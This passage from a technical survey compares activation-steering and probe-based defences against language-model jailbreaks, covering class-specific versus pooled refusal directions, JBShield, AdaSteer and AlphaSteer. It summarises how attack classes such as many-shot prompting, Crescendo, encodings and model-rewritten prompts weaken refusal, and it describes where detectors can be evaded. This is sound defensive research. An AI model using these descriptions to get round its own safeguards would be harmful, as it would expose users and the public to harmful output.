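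Part of this large drop may have little to do with how jailbreaks work. Success rates varied greatly between attacks. On the Mistral model, the median was 26%, while one role-play attack exceeded 90%. A probe could therefore do well on familiar classes by recognising the attack and predicting its usual outcome. If two equally common attacks succeeded 90% and 10% of the time, this shortcut would be right 90% of the time, but it wouldn't help with a new attack.

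Successful jailbreaks were also rare on the better-defended models. On Llama 3.2 3B, the most successful attack worked on 14% of requests, or about 42 prompts, so a single held-out result for that model is based on few examples.

### Why a failed prediction need not mean a failed correction

A correction only has to move successful attacks far enough towards refusal, and can move them further than necessary, whereas a predictor has to put successful and failed attacks on the correct sides of a threshold.

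A probe can predict jailbreak success perfectly on known attack classes while relying partly on a feature that has no effect on refusal. Suppose that activations have two coordinates. A jailbreak succeeds whenever the first is positive, and the second measures how much the prompt reads like role play, which doesn't affect refusal. In the known attack classes, successful prompts have the activation $(1, 1)$ and failed ones $(-1, -1)$. A probe trained on these prompts might add the two coordinates and predict success if the sum is positive, which is correct for all of them.

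In a new attack class with no role play, successful prompts have the activation $(1, -3)$ and failed ones $(-1, -3)$. The sums are −2 and −4, so the probe predicts that every attack will fail and misses all the successful ones. Yet subtracting $(2, 2)$, a vector along the probe's direction, turns $(1, -3)$ into $(-1, -5)$. The model now refuses because the first coordinate, which determines refusal, is negative. The shift in the second coordinate made the probe miss the successful attacks, but the correction still worked because part of it lowered the first coordinate.

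Conversely, a direction can predict well but have little influence on the model's behaviour. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained a linear probe to detect harmful requests, with and without jailbreak wrappers. The probe detected them well, but adding its direction to the activations did not control refusal, while adding the refusal direction did. They added the refusal direction only on prompts that the probe had flagged. On Falcon-Mamba 7B, which processes text without attention, this cut the success rate from 98% to 5% for an attack that prescribes the opening of the answer.

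The harmfulness direction has a milder version of the same weakness. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues added it to harmless requests, the models did not always refuse, and adding the refusal direction generally produced more refusals. The researchers suggest that models use the harmfulness signal to decide whether to refuse, but that it is sometimes not enough on its own.

Kirch and colleagues also ran steering experiments, and the results do not contradict Ball and colleagues either. They used their probes to push activations away from predicted jailbreak success, and harmful compliance fell with all three kinds of probe. But they tested this on 100 harmful requests without any jailbreak, so the results don't show whether a correction transfers between attack classes.

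The MLP probe gave the most effective defence, which the researchers take as evidence that the relevant features are non-linear. But some of its advantage may come from varying the size of the correction, which a linear method could also do. The linear method moved every activation by the same vector. The MLP method adjusted each activation step by step until the probe's output had moved by a set amount, so both the direction and the size of the correction could vary.

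Their conclusion covers only features simple enough for current probes to find, which is what they mean by "universal". They allow that their probes may have missed a shared representation.

### Unsafe instructions without unsafe words

*When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how far apart the directions are for two kinds of dangerous instruction to a language model that plans a household robot's actions. In what the paper calls a textual jailbreak, the wording itself is harmful, as in "ignite the curtain". In a physical jailbreak, such as "microwave an egg", every word is harmless but the action is physically dangerous. Neither kind needs a wrapper or a trick, so the two are not attack classes in the usual sense. Each direction is the mean activation on one kind of dangerous instruction minus the mean on safe instructions, which makes it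 more like a harmfulness direction than a jailbreak vector.

The table gives the angles and their cosines for four sizes of Qwen2.5. The last column shows how many physical cases a probe detected after training on only safe and textual examples.

| Model | Angle between the mean differences | Cosine | Physical cases detected by the textual probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.1° | 0.65 | 19.8% |
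| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6° | 0.58 | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 63.2° | 0.45 | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.7° | 0.38 | 31.6% |

These directions clearly differ but have much in common. For the three smaller models, the cosines are close to the averages that Ball and colleagues found between jailbreak vectors, which transferred well. An angle of 50 or 60 degrees therefore doesn't imply that a shared correction will fail. The angle grows with model size. This might mean larger models distinguish the two dangers more sharply, but the activations also came from a different layer in each model.

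The angles between the trained probes were wider, at 72° to 76°. To get a baseline for the 3B model, Wang and colleagues split the unsafe instructions at random into groups of the same sizes and trained probes on them. These probes were 60° apart on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6°. The difference between textual and physical danger is therefore well beyond chance, but it accounts for only about 16° of the 76° measured in that test. The researchers did not run this check on the mean differences.

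The researchers used a list of 25 keywords to sort the 300 unsafe instructions into 113 textual cases and 187 physical ones. One keyword, "break", appears in 34 of the textual cases and only one of the 300 safe instructions, so some of the angle may reflect vocabulary.

The low detection rates are partly due to a strict threshold. The textual probe raised no false alarms on safe instructions, but most physical cases fell below its threshold. When the researchers classified all 600 instructions on the 3B model by their position along a single direction, the textual direction gave 163 errors and the physical direction gave 159. The textual direction evidently carries some information about physical danger that the strict threshold discarded. However, the study did not test steering, so it cannot show whether adding the textual direction would make a model decline to microwave an egg.

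### How much of a trained defence fits in one direction?

The averages discussed so far come from different prompts given to the same model. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, instead compare two versions of a model on the same prompts. They first train a model to process a jailbroken request as if it were the plain one. Training pushes the model's activations on the jailbroken request towards the original model's activations on the plain request, at the last few template tokens before the model starts to write. About 100 pairs of jailbroken and plain requests per model were enough for an effective defence.

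They then averaged what the training had changed. For each layer $\ell$,

$$d^{(\ell)} = \text{normalise}\Big(\mathbb{E}_i\big[h^{(\ell)}_{\text{trained}}(x_i) - h^{(\ell)}_{\text{original}}(x_i)\big]\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is a jailbroken prompt. This is a cleaner contrast than most, because both models read the same text. Prompt length, topic and wrapper are identical on the two sides, and only the effect of the training remains. The "single direction" is really one direction for each layer.

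The researchers added these directions to the later layers of the original model to test how much of the defence remains after averaging. The table compares the trained defence with steering on five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The steering results use the best multiplier the researchers found for each model.

| Model | ASR before and after training | Jailbreaks refused under steering | Harmless requests refused under steering |
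|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% → 0.0% | 100% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.2% → 2.4% | 99.0% | 56.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% → 1.0% | 72.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 12.2% → 4.5% | 53.2% | – |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5% → 11.2% | 33.7% | 5.1% |

The attack success rate (ASR) and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because a classifier judged whether answers were harmful, while a refusal counted only if the answer opened with a standard phrase such as "I can't". The results for harmless requests were too degraded to use on GPT-OSS, and a moderate share of Phi-4's answers to these requests were empty.

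On Gemma, steering raised the refusal rate on jailbreaks from 7% to about 34%. The trained model refused around 98% of the same jailbreaks, so steering reproduced roughly 30% of the defence's effect on refusal (27 of 91 percentage points). Subtracting the direction from the trained model removed nearly all refusals from both Qwen models but made almost no difference on Gemma. Gemma's defence evidently doesn't depend much on this direction, at least at the strength tested.

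With a steering multiplier of 5, Qwen3 8B refused 61% of jailbreaks and no harmless requests. Doubling the multiplier stopped the remaining jailbreaks but also made the model refuse a fifth of the harmless requests. The 1.7B Qwen model refused more than half of the harmless requests. So a single direction provides most of the defence on Qwen3 8B, but it protects the 1.7B model less than the refusal rates suggest.

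Training can change the activations by a different amount for each prompt, and an average keeps only the constant part. This would explain the shortfall on Gemma. Shah and colleagues think that a better choice of layers, token positions and multiplier might narrow the gap, which makes the 30% a lower limit. Pooling across attack classes cannot explain the gap, because the training and test jailbreaks were all of one type, in which another language model rewrites the request to give it an innocent pretext. Gemma's weak result is therefore, in effect, that of a class-specific direction tested on its own class.

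### Attacks that build up over a long context

Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of an assistant that answers harmful questions or insults the user. The model picks up the pattern and continues it, as it would learn a translation task from a few translated words. The effect grows with the number of examples. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on examples of insults. The share of appropriate answers fell from 98% with no examples to 58% with four. With 48 examples, it was 3% to 4%, depending on which language model judged the answers.

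The researchers tried to defend against the jailbreak by steering the model to be more aware of who had written each part of the prompt, since it might then ignore bad examples that it attributed to the user. One vector represented text that the model recognises as its own. Two others came from contrasting the user's part of a conversation with the assistant's, using either the tags that mark each speaker or the text between them. The researchers tried many layers and several ways of setting the strength, but in every case the vector either was too weak to affect the jailbreak or disrupted both the jailbreak and the model's ordinary use of examples.

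Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the model had never learned to use these vectors in such a context and treated them as noise. To test this, they fine-tuned the model with the vectors in place so that it could adapt to them. This approach had the same weaknesses and never reliably beat fine-tuning without vectors, which raised the share of appropriate answers in the 48-example insult test to 97–100%. They also trained the model on tasks that it could solve only by reading the vectors. It learned those tasks perfectly, but the skill did not carry over to refusing many-shot jailbreaks, so unfamiliarity is at best part of the explanation.

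The vectors tested here encoded authorship, so the result is limited evidence against steering in general, although results like it are often cited that way. The test included neither the refusal direction nor a jailbreak vector computed from many-shot prompts, and either might have done better. Even then, if the attack's effect keeps growing with the number of examples, an attacker can add examples until a correction with a fixed multiplier is too weak. A defender who raises the multiplier in advance will cause more over-refusal on short prompts.

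A long conversation can have a similar effect without any harmful examples. In an attack called Crescendo, the user starts with innocent questions and moves towards the harmful request in small steps, building on the model's own answers. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3 8B's representations to separate harmful from harmless answers in single exchanges, with an accuracy above 99%. They then applied the probes to the final, harmful answer of a Crescendo conversation, keeping the answer the same while varying how many of the preceding turns the model could see. The more turns it saw, the fewer tokens of the answer the probes classified as harmful, and by the end of the conversation they classified most of the answer as harmless.

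The effect seems to come from the accumulated text, not from its division into turns. When the researchers pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, the results were almost the same.

They also tested a version of the model with circuit breakers, a form of fine-tuning that disrupts the model's activations when it starts to produce harmful content. Earlier work had found that this defence reduced the ASR of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%, but 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded. This evidence is indirect because circuit breakers are not steering, and the detailed analysis covers only five conversations. It suggests that a defence will struggle against attacks like Crescendo if it depends on an answer looking harmful and was built only from single exchanges.

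*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) argues that in reasoning models, both the residual stream and the chain of thought carry refusal. It reports tests that used steering to try to make models comply with 100 harmful requests they had refused. A chain of thought written before the steering partly limited its effect, and steering worked better if the model could rewrite its reasoning while being steered. A compliant chain of thought also increased compliance after the steering was switched off. A defence that steers only the final answer might therefore be less effective when the chain of thought is already compliant. Training seems able to overcome this problem. When Shah and colleagues replaced their defended models' reasoning with a compliant version from the original model, every defended model still refused at least 98% of the jailbreaks.

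### Which failures would a class-specific direction repair?

These failures have different causes, and a separate direction for each class helps with only some of them.

A pooled direction contains almost nothing that opposes an attack whose vector shares no component with the other classes, so the obvious remedy is a class-specific direction. None of these studies found such an attack. Physical danger comes closest, and a specific direction did improve detection there. Probes trained on physical cases detected 77% to 81% of them without false alarms, compared with 20% to 33% for the textual probes. The difference would probably be smaller for steering because the two mean differences overlap so much.

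Attack classes sometimes share a component that the model doesn't act on, as with Bosco and Srinivasan's probe direction. Computing the same kind of vector separately for each class would not help much, since each vector could contain that component. A defender would do better to use a direction that controls refusal, such as the refusal direction. The choice of activations can also matter. In the two transformers that Bosco and Srinivasan tested, a refusal direction computed from what attention adds to the residual stream worked as a defence, while one computed from the residual stream itself led to degenerate text. The residual stream is the usual choice, and changing the attack classes would not fix the degenerate text.

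A class-specific direction can miss a non-linear effect for the same reason a pooled one does. Suppose refusal fails whichever way a coordinate moves, and half the prompts in one class move it by 1 and half by −1. The shifts cancel, so the class's own vector is zero. Splitting the class in two would fix this, but if the right correction differs for every prompt, no fixed set of directions will be enough. This may explain Gemma's shortfall in Shah and colleagues' experiment.

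For attacks that build up over a long context, a class-specific direction might be right but applied at the wrong strength. For example, a vector computed from prompts with 16 examples could be too weak against prompts with 48. The vector would also be hard to compute cleanly, because it would come from comparing a long conversation with its plain version, which is a single short request. The difference would include the effect of all the other text in the conversation, most of it harmless, so subtracting it from every long conversation could disturb ordinary ones too. In a reasoning model, the correction would also have to act while the model is writing its chain of thought, before the answer begins.

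## Can a defence choose the right class-specific correction while the model runs?

A deployed defence has to infer the attack class from the prompt before it can choose a correction, whereas researchers testing class-specific directions already know the class. If the defence infers the wrong class, it steers the model with a vector meant for a different attack. A defence that uses one pooled direction doesn't need to identify the class.

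### JBShield's shared and class-specific directions

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) combine a shared direction with class-specific ones in *JBShield*. They tested it on five chat models against nine attack classes, including Base64 encoding, which Ball and colleagues left out, and translation into Zulu.

All attack classes share a toxic direction which, much like the refusal direction, separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Each class also has its own jailbreak direction, which separates its jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. Calibrating the defence for one class takes 30 harmless prompts, 30 plain harmful ones and 30 jailbreaks.

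To compute a jailbreak direction, Zhang and colleagues pair each jailbreak with a random harmful prompt and subtract the activations at the last token. This gives 30 differences, $d_1, \dots, d_{30}$. Instead of averaging them, they take the unit vector that fits them best:

$$v_j = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{30} (v^{\top} d_i)^2$$

Unlike ordinary principal component analysis, this calculation doesn't subtract the mean first, so the result is close to the mean difference if the 30 differences mostly point the same way. The same calculation on harmful and harmless prompts gives the toxic direction $v_t$. For each direction, the researchers use the layer where the two sets of prompts are least similar, so different attack classes can use different layers.

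When a new prompt arrives, the defence compares its activation $h$ with the average harmless activation and the average plain harmful one, each at the appropriate layer. It treats the prompt as a jailbreak only if

$$\cos(h - \bar h_{\text{harmless}},\, v_t) \ge T_t \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(h - \bar h_{\text{harmful}},\, v_j) \ge T_j$$

The calibration prompts determine both thresholds. The toxic test is meant to prevent false alarms when a harmless request merely has an unusual wrapper.

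If a prompt meets both conditions, the defence adds $\delta_t v_t$ at the toxic layer and subtracts $\delta_j v_j$ at the jailbreak layer. The multiplier $\delta_j$ is the distance along $v_j$ between the average jailbreak and the average plain harmful request. The subtraction therefore removes the part of the class's jailbreak vector along $v_j$, which is nearly the same as subtracting the whole vector with a multiplier of 1.

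Detection accuracy averaged 0.95 across the models and attacks. The full defence lowered the average ASR from 61% to 2% and changed MMLU scores by less than 2%. Zhang and colleagues also tested each correction without the other. The table gives average ASRs over the nine attacks, calculated from the published figures for each attack.

| Model | No defence | Both corrections | Class-specific direction only | Toxic direction only |
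|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 10% | 39% | 30% |
| Vicuna 7B | 69% | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| Vicuna 13B | 64% | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 0.2% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 0.2% | 6% | 3% |

Across all five models, 12% of attacks succeeded with only the class-specific direction and 13% with only the toxic direction, which is universal but not pooled. Neither is clearly better, but the two together work better than either alone.

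The averages hide some large differences. On Vicuna 13B, the toxic direction alone let through 58% of attacks that combine a written template with an optimised suffix, and 45% of Puzzler attacks, which hint at the request without stating it. The class-specific directions stopped every attack of both kinds. On Mistral, every Puzzler attack succeeded against either correction alone, but none succeeded when the two were used together.

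Yet the toxic direction alone stopped every Base64 attack and at least 92% of the Zulu attacks on each model, so even attacks that disguise the words of a request don't seem to need their own correction.

The steering strength was set using the calibration prompts, so a larger multiplier might have closed some of these gaps. The toxic direction also benefited from the class-specific detector, which still controlled when steering was applied.

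### Detecting an attack without knowing its class

For their main results, Zhang and colleagues calibrated and tested the detector on the same attack class. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, point out that to do this a defender must know the attack family in advance, because the jailbreak direction and its layer depend on the family.

A defender who doesn't know the class could run all nine detectors on every prompt, but false alarms would accumulate. If each detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts, and their errors were independent, the share flagged by at least one would be

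$$1 - 0.95^9 \approx 37\%$$

The real figure would probably be lower, because the nine detectors share the toxic test. When several detectors flag the same prompt, the defender still has to choose between their corrections, and cosines from different layers are hard to compare.

Alternatively, the defender could use a detector calibrated on another class. On Mistral, such detectors had an accuracy above 0.84 in most cases. The exception was Puzzler, where accuracy was about 0.75 but the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, was below 0.2.

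The toxic test also flags some harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues took 850 jailbreaks from AutoDAN, which generates role-play scenarios, and replaced the harmful content with harmless content. The detector still flagged 3% to 9% of these prompts on three models, and 81% on Mistral and Vicuna 13B. They describe this as a slight decline in performance, but on those two models the defence could steer most of a user's harmless role-play prompts towards refusal.

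It isn't always clear what counts as one class, either. For jailbreaks collected from real users, detection accuracy on Mistral fell from 0.90 with 10 calibration examples to 0.81 with 50. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, although more examples usually reduce overfitting. Another explanation is that these jailbreaks use several techniques, so one direction fits less well as a larger sample includes more of those techniques.

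Detectors calibrated on curated data sets may raise more false alarms in use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four other detectors that rely on a model's internal signals, using four models and twelve attack families. They set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. The same threshold flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

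Tehabsim and colleagues also found that changing a detector's reference examples to catch more attacks from one family can make it miss more from others. Separate detectors have an advantage here because adding one for a new class leaves the existing ones unchanged.

Derya and Sunar found that attackers who know how JBShield works can often get past it, but only rarely past the detector they built to replace it. Their detector doesn't try to identify the attack class. It measures the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers, for each of the last five tokens, which gives a fingerprint $f$ of 15 numbers. From 100 harmless prompts and 100 plain harmful ones, they calculate the mean fingerprint $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each group. The distance from a new prompt to a group is then

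$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

The detector measures a prompt's Mahalanobis distance from two groups, ordinary harmless requests and ordinary harmful ones. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the group varies little. The detector flags prompts that are far from both groups, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

The table compares the two detectors on Llama 3 8B, the only model that Derya and Sunar tested.

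| Attack class | JBShield, calibrated for each class | Rebuilt detector, no class information |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected from users | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Template with optimised suffix (SAA) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generated role play (AutoDAN) | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Request split into parts (DrAttack) | 0.97 | 1.00 |
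| Indirect hints (Puzzler) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Zulu | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Base64 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable. The JBShield figures match the accuracies in the original paper, which also count harmless prompts, while the other column appears to show the share of 50 attacks detected. Still, the rebuilt detector does at least as well on six of the nine classes without any information about them. It is weakest on PAIR, whose fluent prompts produce activations close to those of harmless requests.

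A defence can use the fingerprint to decide when to steer, but not which class-specific direction to use, so the fingerprint would be easier to combine with a pooled direction than with class-specific ones.

### Automatic selection in other tasks

Yu and colleagues computed one correction for each of nine code vulnerabilities and use linear probes to choose which to apply. Each probe checks the activations for signs of one vulnerability. All nine probes run for every token the model generates, and each detection adds the matching correction, so several corrections or none may apply at once. The corrections get weaker as the program gets longer, because their effects would otherwise build up and damage the code.

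Using mean differences as the corrections raised Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's share of secure programs from 76.8% to 84.0%. Using a small neural network to compute a new correction from each activation raised it to 85.7%. On the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, the mean differences raised the share by less than one percentage point.

Yu and colleagues did not test a pooled direction. Their closest comparison uses directions taken from the probes instead of mean differences. When the model applied the corrections regardless of what the probes detected, 81.7% of programs were secure, and the model solved 77.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. When the corrections depended on what the probes detected, 84.3% of programs were secure, and the model solved 82.0% of the problems. Part of this gain probably came from not applying corrections to code that was already safe, which a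 single direction with a detector could also achieve.

On this model, the probes were right 79% of the time. If nine probes made independent errors at that rate, all nine would be right only 12% of the time ($0.79^9$). The method still improved security, which suggests that an occasional unnecessary or missing correction does little harm in this task. But nobody was trying to fool the probes, and the method covers only known vulnerabilities.

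IDEEA, the method of Wang and colleagues, needs no class labels because it groups the activations itself. At selected attention heads, it clusters the activations for desired and undesired behaviour separately, using the same number of clusters for each. It then pairs each undesired cluster with a desired one and takes the difference between their centres as a steering direction. It chooses the set of pairs whose directions are most similar to one another on average.

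While the model runs, one version of IDEEA finds the cluster nearest to the current activation and applies that cluster's direction. Another version applies whichever direction is most closely aligned with the activation.

On TruthfulQA, the nearest-cluster version raised the product of the truthful and informative answer rates by an average of 28.5% over the unsteered models, and the alignment version raised it by 34.2%. Adding a single mean difference at selected attention heads raised it by 16.2%. The strongest method that doesn't choose among corrections uses projections instead of adding a vector. It raised the product by 17.4% and did best on two of the six models.

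These gains may not carry over to jailbreaks. On Llama 2 7B, the alignment version gave slightly fewer truthful answers than the single mean difference (92.9% against 95.7%) but many more informative ones (84.8% against 54.9%), partly because the model declined to answer much less often. A jailbreak defence is supposed to make the model decline.

Wang and colleagues also tested malicious prompts on Llama 3 8B, which is a closer match. The share of safe answers was 74.0% without steering, 79.1% with the single mean difference and 84.7% with the nearest-cluster version. Adding a single sparse autoencoder feature gave 91.7%, so in this test a well-chosen universal direction did better than selecting among several.

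When Wang and colleagues allowed any combination of desired and undesired clusters for each activation, the method did worse on TruthfulQA than the nearest-cluster version on all six models. Keeping the directions similar seems to protect the method from noise in the clusters.

### How accurate does the choice have to be?

Let $p$ be the probability that a defence picks the right attack class. Let $a$ be the ASR under the right correction, $b$ the ASR under a wrong one, and $g$ the ASR under a pooled direction. Class-specific steering does better if

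$$pa + (1-p)b < g$$

If $g$ lies between $a$ and $b$, this is the same as

$$p > \frac{b-g}{b-a}$$

In a hypothetical case, the right correction lets through $a = 1\%$ of attacks, a wrong one lets through $b = 8\%$, and the universal direction lets through $g = 3\%$. The defence must then pick the right class more than 71% of the time ($5/7$) to do better than the universal direction. If a wrong correction lets through 40% of attacks instead of 8%, the required accuracy rises to about 95% ($37/39$).

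Ball and colleagues measured smaller values, $a = 0.3\%$ and $b = 2.7\%$. If a pooled direction let through 1% of attacks, the defence would again need an accuracy of about 71% to match it, and even perfect selection would lower the ASR by only 0.7 percentage points. A classifier is hardly worth building for attacks like these. It would be more useful for classes that other vectors work poorly against, such as the short-word style rules on MPT.

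Average accuracy can be misleading because attackers choose which class to use. A classifier that is right 98% of the time on nine classes but 50% of the time on a tenth has an average accuracy of 93%. With $a = 1\%$ and $b = 40\%$, an attacker who uses the tenth class succeeds 20.5% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the defence steers every attack. If a detector decides when to steer, it will miss a share $m$ of attacks, which then succeed at the undefended rate $u$. The overall ASR becomes

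$$mu + (1-m)\big(pa + (1-p)b\big)$$

In the JBShield experiments, $u$ averaged 61%. At that value, a detector that misses 5% of attacks leaves an overall ASR of 4%, even if the defence always picks the right correction and $a$ is 1%. A pooled direction with an ASR of 3% when applied to every prompt would do better, but it would also steer every harmless request. If both defences rely on the same detector, they miss the same attacks, and the original condition applies to the attacks they detect.

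In practice, some missed attacks would have failed anyway, which may be why JBShield's final ASR is so low despite its detection errors.

### Combined and unfamiliar attacks

An attacker can also combine techniques, for example by putting a split payload inside a role play. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry benchmark, sorts attacks into 17 categories by their dominant mechanism. This avoids counting an attack twice, but a defence that corrected only the dominant mechanism would leave the others uncorrected.

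How much this matters depends on how the effects combine. If two attacks' displacements add up, the combined attack moves the activation by $v_1 + v_2$. Subtracting only $v_1$ leaves $v_2$, while subtracting both vectors corrects the attack completely. Subtracting twice the pooled direction $s$ leaves only the class remainders, $u_1 + u_2$.

The effects may overlap instead, because the second attack can't suppress a refusal signal that the first has already removed. If the shared component appears only once, the combined displacement is $s + u_1 + u_2$. Subtracting $v_1$ then leaves $u_2$, subtracting $s$ leaves $u_1 + u_2$, and subtracting both class vectors overshoots by $s$. The overshoot only strengthens refusal, which is harmless if the prompt is an attack but makes a false alarm worse.

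Yu and colleagues add the corrections together when several probes respond. A defender could instead treat each combination as its own class, as Ball and colleagues did with one combined attack. But 17 mechanisms form 136 pairs and 680 groups of three. At 30 examples each, as in JBShield, the pairs alone would require more than 4,000 jailbreaks.

If an attack belongs to a new class, a defence that has corrections only for known classes will apply a wrong one or none. A direction pooled across the known classes is a sensible fallback because it is likely to be closer to the new class's vector than any single known class's vector is.

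The defence could also use the break-even formula to decide when to fall back on the pooled direction. It would apply a class-specific correction only if its estimated probability of having the right class exceeds $(b-g)/(b-a)$.

This rule depends on reliable probability estimates, and a classifier can assign a high probability to the wrong class when an input is unlike its training data. A defender could reduce this risk by measuring how far a prompt's activations are from each known attack class and using the pooled direction when all the distances are large. An attacker could still evade this check with a prompt that resembles a known class but relies on a different technique.

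## What lies between one direction and one per class?

A defence can adapt to each prompt without identifying the prompt's attack class. These methods usually block more attacks than a fixed vector or cause fewer refusals of harmless requests, but for different reasons. Some use a better direction. Others steer along an ordinary refusal direction with better control over when and how strongly to steer, and a few also have many more parameters to fit. A gain from better control is weak evidence about whether averaging over attack classes makes the direction worse.

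### Steering some prompts harder than others

The simplest adaptive defence keeps one refusal vector $r$ and decides for each prompt whether to add it. A common baseline of this type is conditional activation steering, or CAST. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, describe the general scheme. The defence compares the prompt's activation with a reference $c$ for malicious prompts and steers only if the two are similar enough:

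$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \lambda r & \text{if } \text{sim}(h, c) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

CAST uses the same direction for every attack, so anything it gains over steering all prompts comes from choosing which prompts to steer. Zhao and colleagues tested CAST as a baseline for AdaSteer, on seven attacks and three models, and found little benefit on two of them. The average ASR fell from 62% to 37% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 59% to 58% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 70% to 66% on Gemma 2 9B. An attack that writes the request in a cipher succeeded every time on all three models, with or without CAST. Encoded text probably never met the condition, since its activations need not resemble those of the malicious prompts used to compute $c$.

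Sheng and colleagues got a much better result from CAST on Gemma, with an average ASR of 27% across seven attacks, six of which the other study also used. How well conditional steering works may therefore depend heavily on how the researcher sets the condition.

AdaSteer replaces the yes-or-no condition with a strength that varies continuously. Its main direction, $d_R$, is the mean activation on refused harmful requests minus the mean $\mu$ on answered ones. Zhao and colleagues took harmful requests that the model had answered, recorded how strongly they had to steer each one before the model refused, and fitted a straight line to the results:

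$$\lambda_r = w_r\,(h-\mu)^{\top} d_R + b_r$$

The further a prompt lies from refusal, the harder the defence pushes. Some harmless requests also lie far from refusal, though, and would get the same push. Zhao and colleagues distinguish them with a second direction, $d_H$, which runs from answered harmful requests to answered harmless ones. A prompt's position along $d_H$ sets another strength, $\lambda_c$, through a line fitted to harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. The full correction is

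$$h' = h + \lambda_r\, d_R + \lambda_c\,(d_R^{\top} d_H)\, d_R$$

The bracketed factor is a number, so both terms move the activation along $d_R$. AdaSteer therefore measures each prompt along two directions but steers it along only one at each layer. If a jailbreak and a harmless question lie equally far from refusal, the first term is the same for both. The harmless question lies further along $d_H$, so its second term is larger. When the bracketed factor is negative, that larger term cancels more of the first term's push.

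With AdaSteer, the average attack success rate across the seven attacks was 8% on Llama and Qwen and 14% on Gemma, and no attack succeeded more than 25% of the time. Over-refusal fell from 5.6% to 2.2% on Llama and from 13.8% to 7.2% on Gemma, but rose from 5.0% to 8.9% on Qwen.

The formula suggests that the gain comes from controlling the steering strength, but the baselines also compute their vectors differently, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. A better baseline would steer along $d_R$ at the best fixed strength. The attack classes also may not have been new to the defence, because Zhao and colleagues adjusted it on a small development set of jailbreaks that shared no prompts with the test set but could have shared techniques.

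### Leaving harmless activations alone

AlphaSteer computes the correction from the whole activation, using a learned matrix $\Delta$:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

Sheng and colleagues want $\Delta h$ to be zero for harmless prompts and equal to the refusal vector $r$ for malicious ones. For the first requirement they use the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of vectors at right angles to all of them. They put the harmless activations into the columns of a matrix $H_b$ and find the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^{\top}$ whose eigenvalues are zero. With these as the columns of $U$, the matrix

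$$P = U U^{\top}$$

keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space, so it turns every harmless activation in the sample into zero. If $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$, the correction then vanishes on those activations whatever $\tilde\Delta$ is. A regression chooses $\tilde\Delta$ so that the correction comes as close as possible to $r$ on the malicious activations $H_m$:

$$\min_{\tilde\Delta}\ \lVert \tilde\Delta P H_m - R\rVert + \alpha \lVert \tilde\Delta P\rVert$$

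Every column of $R$ is a copy of $r$, and the second term discourages overfitting.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that activations have three dimensions, that the model refuses when the first number exceeds 3, and that $r = (5, 0, 0)$. The two harmless prompts in the sample have activations $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 3, 0)$. Only vectors along the third axis are at right angles to both, so $P$ keeps the third number and sets the others to zero. Two known attacks have third numbers of 2 and 4. The regression fits a factor $w$ that brings $2w$ and $4w$ as close as possible to 1. Without the overfitting term, $w$ is 0.3.

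| Prompt | Activation | Share of $r$ added | Steered activation | Refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1, 0) | No |
| Another harmless question | (1, 3, 0) | 0 | (1, 3, 0) | No |
| Role play (known) | (1, 4, 2) | 0.6 | (4, 4, 2) | Yes |
| Payload splitting (known) | (2, 3, 4) | 1.2 | (8, 3, 4) | Yes |
| New attack | (1, 2, 0.5) | 0.15 | (1.75, 2, 0.5) | No |

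The new attack gets through because it barely differs from harmless prompts on the third axis, the only one the defence measures. An unfamiliar kind of harmless prompt whose third number is 2 would get the same push as the role play.

In a real model, a large sample of harmless activations uses almost every direction at least slightly. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest eigenvalues as zero, so harmless activations still change slightly.

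The matrix looks as if it could give each attack its own direction, but the formula rules this out. Because all the columns of $R$ are the same, the solution always has the form $\Delta = r w^{\top}$ for some vector $w$, so that

$$h' = h + \lambda\,(w^{\top} h)\, r$$

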